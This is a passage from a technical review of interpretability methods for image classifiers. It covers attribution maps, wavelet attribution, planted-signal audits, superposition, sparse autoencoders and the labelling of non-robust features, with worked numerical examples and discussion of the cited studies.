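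Integrated gradients avoids this by blending gradually from a baseline picture b, often plain black, to the photograph x, and averaging the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt

With a baseline that has no stripes, the score rises at a rate of 2 over the first half of the path and stays flat over the second. The average rate is 1, so the stripes get full credit. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(b). But a pixel that equals the baseline gets no credit whatever its role, so with a black baseline, the fur of a perfectly black cat can't count as evidence.

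### Where the evidence lies and what it is

Attribution shows where the evidence is in an image, but labeling a concept requires identifying what that evidence is. In the running example, a direction's value is the signed sum of 10,000 noisy pixels, so its derivative with respect to each pixel is the sign s_i that the pixel has in the sum. A heat map of the derivatives' absolute values is a uniform grey because every value is 1.

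Gradient times input and integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero) both give pixel i the credit s_i·x_i. In pictures of the positive class, these credits add up to about 300, and each pixel's average credit is 0.03, or 0.01% of the total. In any single picture, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is much larger than that average, so about 51.2% of the pixels count for the correct class and 48.8% against it. The map therefore looks like static, even though it is entirely faithful to what the model computes. Averaging the maps of 10,000 such pictures would reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 and leave an almost even grey, which correctly indicates that the evidence is spread across the whole image.

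The signed gradient is much more informative than its absolute value, because it lists every s_i and so describes the direction exactly. Taking the absolute value removes the signs, which are all that distinguish this signal from any other evenly spread one. In a deep network, the gradient also changes from image to image, so each gradient describes the direction only for images close to the one it was computed on.

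Now suppose the signal is confined to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with a shift of 0.3 per pixel instead of 0.03. The signed sum over the patch is as reliable as before, at three standard deviations from zero, but each pixel in the patch now gets 1% of the credit on average and the pixels outside it get none. The map shows a sharp square. If the square contains something visible, knowing its location is nearly enough to name it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added a visible patch to some of the training photographs of dogs in CIFAR-10 and then to test photographs of ships. The network misclassified patched ships more often when more of the dog photographs had carried the patch in training. Someone who finds such a patch with a map can look at it, describe it and paste it into another picture.

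Knowing the location is useful even if the square contains only faint static. A person can cut the square out of one picture and paste it into another, and the direction's value changes as expected, so the description "whatever is in that square" passes the intervention test. The description fails the prediction test because the person cannot tell by eye which new pictures contain the signal.

### Why the gradients of robust models look clearer

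Gradients of ordinary networks usually look like speckle, while those of robust models tend to trace the outlines of objects. Ilyas and colleagues offer a reason, using two bell-shaped clouds of data with averages +μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ (the table of how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together). The best ordinary classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. If the pixels vary independently, each pixel's gradient is proportional to its class difference divided by its variance, so a pixel with a tiny but very regular difference can dominate.

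They proved that robust training leaves μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the adversary gets stronger. In effect, the robust classifier treats every pixel as noisier than it is, and the correction matters most for the quietest pixels.

An example with two pixels shows the effect. Pixel A averages ±1 in the two classes, with a variance of 1, and pixel B averages ±0.2, with a variance of 0.01. The ordinary gradient weights B 20 times as heavily as A and makes an angle of 76° with the line joining the class averages. With λ = 10, the adversary's changes have a typical length of about 0.3, which is enough to reverse B but not A. The gradient then weights B only 1.7 times as heavily as A, and the angle falls to 49°.

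The gradient-alignment theorem generalizes this result. Over all possible μ, the largest angle between the classifier's gradient and the difference between the two class averages can be smaller for the robust classifier. That difference often looks like something a person can recognize, so a gradient closer to it often will too.

Alignment makes a gradient resemble the difference between the classes, but whether a person finds that difference meaningful depends on the data. In the running example, all pixels have the same variance, so the ordinary gradient already lies exactly along the line between the class averages, yet it still looks like static.

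In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether a gradient that looks meaningful is also more faithful. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient, then made one data set that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. They trained a new network on each data set and compared the accuracies. If large gradients mark the pixels that matter, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

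For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the top-ranked pixels were worse than the bottom-ranked ones whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For robust ResNets, the top-ranked pixels were better, and their advantage grew with the strength of the adversary used in training. Results were mixed for simpler networks with ordinary training. The top-ranked pixels were better on photographs of house numbers, but the ranking did no better than a random one on pictures of clothes.

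The test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels rather than what the original network used. The choice of pixels also depends on the picture, so the shape of the mask could itself reveal the class. In addition, the test cannot detect a correct attribution when the signal is spread evenly. In the running example, any 1,000 of the 10,000 pixels give an accuracy of 83%, so the top and bottom tenths would give the same accuracy even though the gradient is exactly right.

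Shah and colleagues' second experiment avoids these problems because they knew where the evidence was. Each picture had two blocks, stacked in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the square pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit.

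Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for cases where the gradient marks places in an image where evidence appears only in other images of the data set. They proved that leakage occurs in an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, where the gradient is equally large in every block that could have contained the signal and zero in all other blocks.

For robust models, clearer gradients were also more faithful, meaning that they marked the pixels that determined the model's decision. The same can't be assumed of methods that clean up the gradients of an ordinary network. Shah and colleagues point out that several methods with better-looking maps fail basic checks that the plain gradient passes, such as changing when someone randomises the network's weights. Leakage is also less of a defect for labelling a direction than for explaining a single decision. A gradient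 on the empty block correctly indicates that a digit drawn there would change the score, which is what someone needs to know to describe a direction in general.

### Attribution to scales and waves

A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a sum of small patterns, each with a position, a size and an orientation. If z is the list of their strengths and W⁻¹ is the calculation that turns them back into pixels, the chain rule gives the derivative ∂F(W⁻¹(z))/∂z, and every gradient method works as before. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) does this for plain, smoothed and integrated gradients. The resulting maps separate horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at each scale, so they give some information about what the signal is, which a pixel map lacks.

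The benefit is easiest to see if the random signs of the running example are replaced by a checkerboard of alternating +1 and −1. Each pixel still gets 0.01% of the credit, and the pixel map still looks like static. But the simplest wavelets compare neighbouring pixels in blocks of 2 by 2, and in these coordinates all the average credit goes to the finest diagonal detail. In a Fourier transform it goes to a single wave. A researcher can then draw the checkerboard and add it at a strength of 0.06, which raises the signed sum by 600. (They also need the alignment, since a checkerboard shifted by one pixel lowers the sum by 600.)

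With the original random signs, the finest scale would receive about 75% of the credit because it contains 7,500 of the 10,000 wavelet strengths, and the three orientations would split that credit about equally. The resulting description, "fine detail in all directions", also fits nearly every other kind of static. Changing coordinates helps when the signal is simple in the new coordinates.

In real photographs, the scale of a detail can suggest a name for it. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) splits one important region, an animal's ear, into detail at 1 to 2 pixels, which it interprets as fur, and detail at 2 to 4 pixels, which it interprets as the ear's shape. In the aerial photographs in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), detail at 1 to 2 pixels corresponds to objects 0.1 to 0.2 metres across. But the word "fur"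 comes from a person looking at the ear. The wavelet map could look the same if the network were using a brittle pattern at the same scale and place, so this kind of label may well fail the separation test.

Kasmi and colleagues averaged 1,000 explanations of ImageNet pictures and found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did. This fits the idea that ordinary networks use brittle fine detail, but it doesn't identify any particular signal.

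Researchers can also supply their own list of patterns. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) rewrite a picture as a sum of a few entries from a list chosen in advance, such as small striped patches of known angle, size and position. They then divide the model's output among those entries and a leftover term, which holds whatever the list fails to reproduce. The procedure drops entries that account for too little of the picture, so a faint signal would probably end up in the leftover term even if the list contained it. If that term received a large share of the output, an auditor would at least know that the named patterns don't explain it. The approach can work for technical signals. Schnake and colleagues report that earlier work by Kauffmann and others used attribution to frequencies to show that anomaly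 detectors were sensitive to antialiasing, the smoothing of jagged edges in digital images.

### Does filtering remove noise or signal?

Other researchers treat the fine detail in gradients as noise. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of it to max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations and leaves the checkerboard pattern that Olah and colleagues had noticed. They found similar detail in an untrained ResNet-50, and much less of it when they replaced max-pooling with averaging. At least part of the fine detail is therefore an artefact of the network's design.

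Muzellec and colleagues address this by removing frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. They choose the cut-off that maximises a faithfulness score. A map scores well if adding its top pixels to a blank picture quickly raises the class probability and deleting them from the photograph quickly lowers it. For a ResNet-50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. A second measure of fidelity barely changed, which they attribute to its bias towards fine detail. They acknowledge that the choice of metrics remains an open question.

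They conclude that the fine detail is uninformative, partly because the filtered gradient predicts the effect of small changes almost as well as the unfiltered one. That seems too strong. Adversarial perturbations are computed from the unfiltered gradient, and Ilyas and colleagues showed in their relabelling experiment that networks can learn to classify clean photographs from such perturbations alone. The gradient must therefore contain real signals, although the experiment did not measure how many of them are in the fine detail.

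Choosing the cut-off by a score gives the brittle signals some protection. In the running example, filtering would make gradient times input rank the pixels worse, so the procedure would leave the gradient unfiltered. But in a real network, the pooling artefacts and the brittle signals can share frequencies. If removing the artefacts raises the score by more than losing the signals lowers it, the procedure will remove both. One could test this directly by building the relabelled pictures from filtered gradients and measuring how much accuracy remains.

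### Tests with planted signals

Researchers can test attribution by planting a signal, confirming that the network uses it, and checking whether the maps show it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The networks trained on the first set clearly used it. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat, was 0.92 when the watermark was still more common on dogs and 0.79 when it no longer was.

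Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained on images without one. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. They also gave the watermark much less importance when the software stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, as expected of methods that multiply by the pixel's value.

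Some of that credit was probably accurate, because the watermark slightly affected networks that had not been trained on it. Attribution can also respond to training. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added a watermark to images of zebras in a zebra-or-horse task. The watermark already ranked around second of twelve picture parts when it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. But a method that favours conspicuous edges is badly suited to faint signals.

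Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a planted signal that the user does not already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they chose one class and added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to its images. They then added the signal to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if it moved more than 85% of these images to the chosen class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

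They compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the signal, using an index of visual similarity on which unrelated natural images score below 0.005. For the tag on hand X-rays, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.65 and 0.67. For the blur they scored between 0.19 and 0.21, and no method exceeded 0.35 on any of the three data sets. (An appendix table gives much higher figures for the blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a name that the paper does not define, so the blur result is less secure than the one for the tag.)

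The maps also gave false positives. When a normal network received hand X-rays with the tag, its maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag. This agrees with the results of Clark and colleagues.

To test whether the maps would help an unsuspecting user, who may have no picture containing the signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from normal and defective networks on clean pictures. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. They conclude that the maps fail to reveal the defect, but this similarity is weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ. A user with only one network also has no second network to compare it with, and a map of a clean picture cannot show where the tag would be.

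Their study with 200 participants is more convincing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw only the defective model's predictions gave a median of 4. With SmoothGrad maps the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals, so the maps lowered their confidence but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV. This method measures how strongly a class depends on a concept for which the user supplies example pictures, so the user must already have the right concept in mind.

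Unlike non-robust features, the blur is something people can see and name, yet of all the signals, the maps located it worst. Blurring removes edges, so methods that favour edges would tend to highlight other parts of the image. A faint pattern without a name should be even harder to locate, though none of these studies planted one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for unknown signals and argues that some explanations may be effective. Detecting that something is wrong would be valuable, but it is easier than describing the signal. More recent audits also focus on location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most earlier analyses for assuming that people can see the cue, and offers an automated method for finding candidate regions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut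 Groups* (2026) groups maps into recurring spatial patterns, but relies on sensitive attributes the auditor already knows.

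## How dictionary learning splits activations into features

Feature visualization and attribution both start from a direction that a researcher has already chosen, often a single channel. That is a poor choice if the network spreads each feature over many channels. Dictionary learning instead searches for a long list of directions such that, for any given picture, only a few of them add up to the layer's activations. Researchers don't specify which features to find, so in principle the search could find the direction of a signal that people cannot see.

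### More features than dimensions

Researchers who use dictionary learning assume that a layer's activations h are a weighted sum of feature directions, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is a direction of length one and each a is the strength of that feature in the current picture. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and networks seem to need more. For example, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Some of the directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition.

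Overlap causes interference. A later layer can measure feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j, and the result is

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i).

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is the contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to v_j. That contribution is usually small as long as most features are absent from most pictures.

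For example, a layer with only two numbers can store four features: evidence for a dog, a cat, a truck and a ship. It can put dog and truck at opposite ends of one axis and cat and ship at opposite ends of the other, so its two numbers are dog minus truck and cat minus ship. A picture of a dog alone, at strength 1, gives (1, 0). The dot product of (1, 0) with the dog direction is 1 and with the truck direction is −1, and setting negative numbers to zero removes the false reading for truck. But a dog and a truck of equal strength in the same picture give (0, 0), so both dot products are 0 and neither is detected. If such pictures are rare, the network loses little by storing four features in two dimensions.

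### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to copy one layer's activations using only a few active units at a time. The classifier does not change. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version.

1. The encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers, called latents: z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b). Training sets the matrix W_enc and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.
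2. The decoder has a direction d_i for each latent, its dictionary entry, and adds up the entries in proportion to the latents: x′ = Σ z_i d_i.
3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The first term of this loss is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activations and their copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, a longer list of latents could copy the activations perfectly in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the loss would favour one that matches the network's features. Each active latent adds to the penalty, so training favours dictionaries that need few entries per picture. In the two-number layer, the entries (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would recover the four features, with one active latent for a picture of a single object.

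Real dictionaries are much larger. Stevinson and colleagues used SAEs that turn 768 numbers from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, into 49,152 latents.

### How a weak but influential signal drops out

The reconstruction loss measures the length of the error, not what the rest of the network does with the missing part.

Suppose the activations consist of a single unit-length dictionary entry with strength a, and the SAE reproduces it with strength c. The loss is (a − c)² + λc. Its slope with respect to c is −2(a − c) + λ, which is zero at c = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the entry's strength by λ/2, an effect called shrinkage. If a is below λ/2, the loss is lowest at c = 0, because c can't be negative, and the SAE omits the entry.

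With λ = 0.2, an entry for visible fur with strength 1 is reconstructed as 0.9. An entry for a brittle signal with strength 0.05 is reconstructed as zero, because dropping it adds 0.0025 to the loss, while copying it exactly would add 0.01. But a later layer may multiply the brittle signal by 40, which adds 2 to the score for "cat" and multiplies the odds of that answer by e², or about 7.4. The fur would make the same contribution with a weight of 2. Someone who reads only the dictionary would find 90% of the fur's contribution and none of the brittle signal's.

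However, a signal that is faint in the picture can be strong inside the network. In the running example, the shift is 0.03 per pixel. A first-layer unit that multiplies every pixel by its sign, adds up the products and divides by 100 has an average value of +3 or −3, with noise of size 1. An SAE with λ = 0.2 would keep a signal of strength 3 almost intact. Shrinkage is therefore a risk for signals that are still weak in the layer the SAE copies, and we can't tell whether a signal is one of them from the fact that people can't see it.

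Newer SAEs shrink latent values less. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two common types. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a latent at its full value if it exceeds a learned threshold, and its penalty depends on how many latents are active instead of how large they are. Both types largely correct the underestimate for the latents they keep, although Engels and colleagues still found reconstructed vectors about 10% too short in one widely used collection of SAEs.

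Both types of SAE can drop weak entries. TopK drops the entry with strength 0.05 whenever k others are stronger. If the loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, keeping an entry of strength a lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ, and 0.05² is 0.0025. More generally, these SAEs keep or drop an entry based on its size in the layer, regardless of its effect on the output. Bereska and colleagues mention one kind of remedy, end-to-end training, which also uses the network's output to train the SAE.

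A preliminary experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that real SAEs keep much of what makes attacks work. They took 10,000 pictures that CLIP classified correctly, along with attacked copies that it misclassified, and replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. In layers 2, 5 and 8, this restored the right label for only 1% to 2% of the attacked pictures. In layer 11 the figure was 11%, but that SAE also made the network misclassify 14% of the clean pictures.

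This is evidence against the idea that SAEs simply filter out brittle signals, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because an attack can make a signal far stronger than it naturally is. With λ = 0.2, a signal that an attack raises from 0.05 to 0.5 would remain in the reconstruction, while the same signal in an unaltered photograph would still be lost.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

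Engels and colleagues studied the error x − x′, the part of an activation x that an SAE fails to reproduce, which researchers call dark matter. They worked with language models (Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), so their results apply to vision models only by analogy. They tested how well linear functions of x could predict the error and its squared length. These functions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the SAE.

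A dropped signal would most likely turn up in the linearly predictable part of the error. In the one-entry calculation, the error after the entry vanishes is the whole entry, a·d, which can be computed by projecting x onto d. The linearly predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and Engels and colleagues suspect that it contains most of the features the SAE has not yet learned.

By contrast, the unpredictable part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, at least in the middle layers they studied and when the number of active latents stayed the same. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, the SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. They think the unpredictable part may consist of nonlinear combinations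 of features, in which case a larger dictionary might never capture it.

Both parts affect what the model does, since adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered the model's lost accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues also cite Wes Gurnee's earlier finding that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. Later work found no such difference when the comparison used changes along the line between two real activations. The errors are therefore no more harmful than typical differences between inputs, though those differences can still matter a great deal.

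A similar study of a vision model could look for brittle signals directly. Researchers could add a known signal to photographs, measure how much of the resulting change in activations ends up in the error, and check whether that part alone alters the classification.

### Adversarial directions as interference

So far we have assumed that a brittle signal has its own direction, which the dictionary either finds or misses. A rival account is that the directions attackers exploit are by-products of overlap between other features.

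The two-number layer shows how this could work. Suppose a picture has strengths of 1.0 for dog, 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for truck and 0.1 for ship. The layer computes (0.9, 0.7), so the network answers "dog". An attacker lowers dog and ship by 0.08 each and raises cat and truck by 0.08 each. Dog is still the strongest feature, at 0.92 against 0.88 for cat, but the layer now computes (0.74, 0.86), and the network answers "cat". Half of the effect came from the truck and ship features, which have nothing to do with the choice between a dog and a cat. In a layer with four numbers, one per feature, the same attack would fail.

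The correct way to describe the direction of this change is to list the features it alters: more cat and truck, less dog and ship, in equal amounts. The direction has no concept of its own, so people who look at its effect on pictures won't find a name for it. In a real network the list could be long, but it would consist of ordinary features, some of which may have names.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of evidence values in groups, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. A small linear network has to compress the list into fewer numbers than there are classes and then choose a class. Because the totals always determine the correct answer, an attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct one does not. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the most efficient attack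 changes each input in proportion to

w_i·(w_t − w_s),

where w_i is the direction of the class that the input supports, w_s is the direction of the original class and w_t that of the target. Attacks that they computed by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random changes scored 0). When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

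The account also explains why an attack on one network can fool another. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange the directions in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with only 5% when the data didn't determine the arrangement and it differed between networks.

An independent replication reproduced these trends. With two numbers in the layer, accuracy under attack fell from 100% for two classes to 18.7% for eight. Stevinson and colleagues had proposed that features which often occur together move apart to avoid interference. In the replication, these features moved apart only if the layer had enough room. Otherwise they collapsed onto a shared direction, which the original theory did not predict.

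The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicts how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class.

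The wider network's accuracy under attack was 13.8%, against 11.5% for the narrow one, but it should have been much more robust if this interference were the main cause of vulnerability. It also kept a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy (15% against 20%). Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that a lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability, and they consider the figures consistent with a targeted geometric mechanism. But the wider network had little overlap between class directions and was still easy to fool, so most of its vulnerability probably came from something else. The cause could be interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or brittle signals in the data. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

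The rival account also has to explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned to classify clean photographs from perturbations alone. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features, from which a new network can learn. This explains the version with random targets well but is less convincing for the version with fixed targets, where strong features indicate the wrong label. For the new network to recognise clean cats there, the mixture must include features weak enough for the attack to reverse, which are non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

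The two accounts are therefore compatible. A network may store non-robust features in superposition, and an attacker may exploit both the features and their overlap. Interference alone might explain some of the perturbations that other networks learn nothing from.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If attackers exploit interference, adversarial training should lead networks to store fewer overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis first tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the networks stored and the more vulnerable they became. Vulnerability dipped, however, when the features formed opposite pairs, like dog and truck above. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features, and an ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features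 as the robust one they compared it with.

Nobody can count the features of a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a substitute in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately the more robust the network was. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any explanation except reduced superposition. Another possibility is that robust training concentrates the activations in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier for any method to reconstruct.

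Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked pictures activate more latents. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean pictures to 351 for pictures attacked by projected gradient descent. Interference would produce this increase, but it could also happen because the SAE has only learned to represent clean pictures with few latents, and needs many to approximate activations unlike any in its training. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition in real networks to observe its effect on robustness.

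Bereska and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a different measure. They calculated each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many pictures and defined the effective number of features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

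By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. On two-class tasks, the effective number of features grew up to twofold, while on ten-class tasks it could fall by up to 60%. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while a network without it has to lose some.

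This shows that adversarial training need not reduce superposition. It does not flatly contradict Gorton and Lewis, whose toy networks were short of capacity and whose real networks had to distinguish a thousand classes. However, F has a weakness for present purposes because weak latents hardly affect it, as the example with unequal shares shows. A network could lose all its faint, brittle features while strengthening its visible ones, and F might rise.

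Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. He used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 numbers, but chose in advance which features were robust, multiplying the 30 robust features by 6.0 and the 70 non-robust ones by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100. On this view, ordinary networks need superposition partly because they store many non-robust features, and adversarial training reduces superposition by removing those features.

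The experiment all but guarantees this outcome. Elimadi set the attack's size to 10% of the average length of an input, or about 1.0 to 1.4. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can be several times larger. A strong feature is at least 4.7 when present, so the attack is too small to erase it. The network also only has to reproduce its input, without class labels, so the weak features are not "useful" in the sense of correlating with a correct label. Elimadi describes his setup as an approximation and proposes repeating the test on real networks with SAEs.

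Bereska and colleagues suggest training one shared dictionary on an ordinary and a robust network. If Elimadi is right, some dictionary entries should be active only in the ordinary network, and these would be natural candidates for the directions of non-robust features.

### Dictionaries for vision models

A brief search of papers from 2025 onward found no vision-model SAE with a latent shown to track a signal people cannot perceive. This is weak evidence that no such work exists, but the studies the search found show why researchers could easily overlook such latents.

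*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to CLIP and to DINOv2, another vision transformer. It requires explanations to be interpretable to humans, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough for interventions. These requirements are close to those for a usable label. But if researchers select latents because their top pictures make sense to people, they will discard any latent whose top pictures share only a pattern that people cannot see.

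Detectors of faked images are a more promising place to look, because the traces they rely on can be subtle. In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) trained SAEs on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that handles images and text, using 250 real and 250 fake faces. They also measured how the encoder's activations changed when they warped faces, changed their lighting, blurred their edges or shifted their colours, each at eight strengths. They report that some latents correlate with known types of artefact, and leave full labelling to later work.

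People can see all four kinds of alteration, at least when they are strong. The SAEs also had only one latent for every eight dimensions of the layer, so they compressed the activations and could not have listed more features than dimensions. Still, gradual alteration would work equally well for invisible signals. A researcher could add the sign pattern of the running example to photographs at eight strengths and look for latents that become more active as the pattern gets stronger. This would show which latents respond to a signal the researcher already knows, but not what an unknown latent responds to.

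### What a dictionary entry can do without a label

A dictionary entry has an exact rule for computing its latent and an exact direction in the layer, d_i, even before anyone describes it. A researcher can therefore run one version of the intervention test by adding a multiple of d_i to the activations, or subtracting it, and recording how the output changes. This test works whether or not the entry means anything to people, so it can show that an entry for an invisible signal affects the classifier's decision.

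Adding the signal to a photograph is harder because the researcher has to use feature visualization again, searching for a change in the pixels that raises the latent's activation. If features overlap, the search may do this by slightly changing many other features, without adding the signal that activates the latent in natural pictures.

A latent with no description fails the prediction test. The encoder can compute its value for a new picture only after the classifier has processed that picture, so a person needs a description to predict the value beforehand.

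Separation is the most doubtful of the three for non-robust features. A dictionary may not separate correlated signals, because the sparsity penalty can favor merging them. Suppose that a brittle signal for "cat" and the visible cat always occur together, with strengths of 3 and 4 along directions at right angles. Two separate entries would incur a penalty of 7λ. A single entry along their combined direction reproduces both with a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and incurs only 5λ. Training a TopK SAE also favors the combined entry, because it uses one of the k places instead of two.

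The top pictures for the combined entry would all show cats, so "cat" would seem a good label, even though people cannot see part of what activates the entry. To distinguish the two signals, the SAE would need training pictures in which they occur separately, such as the fixed-target pictures of Ilyas and colleagues. Even that would fail if the classifier itself had merged the signals, as the toy networks in the replication did when they ran out of capacity.

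An entry that no word describes passes all three tests only if someone can translate it back into pixels. This is easy for the first-layer unit in the running example. Its weights are the 10,000 signs, each divided by 100, so a researcher can use them to compute the value from a new picture, distinguish the pattern from other static and add it to a picture. In a deep layer, many nonlinear steps separate the entry from the pixels, and the dictionary does not describe those steps.

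## How labels are put into words and tested

Drawings, heat maps and dictionary entries give a researcher material about a direction, but someone still has to put a label into words. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate the direction most, have a person or a model describe what they share, and score the description on other inputs. This can take very little work. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the researchers gave a language model up to five top inputs for each feature and had it complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." in a single request. The model then judged whether other high-scoring inputs, and some random ones, fitted the description. The researchers had instructed it to be specific and not to hedge in its description, which left little room to answer that the inputs shared nothing visible.

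### Where the words come from

Early automated methods chose labels from a fixed list. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used pictures in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to each of about 1,200 concepts, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, they found the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with each concept's pixels by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The unit got the label with the highest IoU, if that exceeded 0.04.

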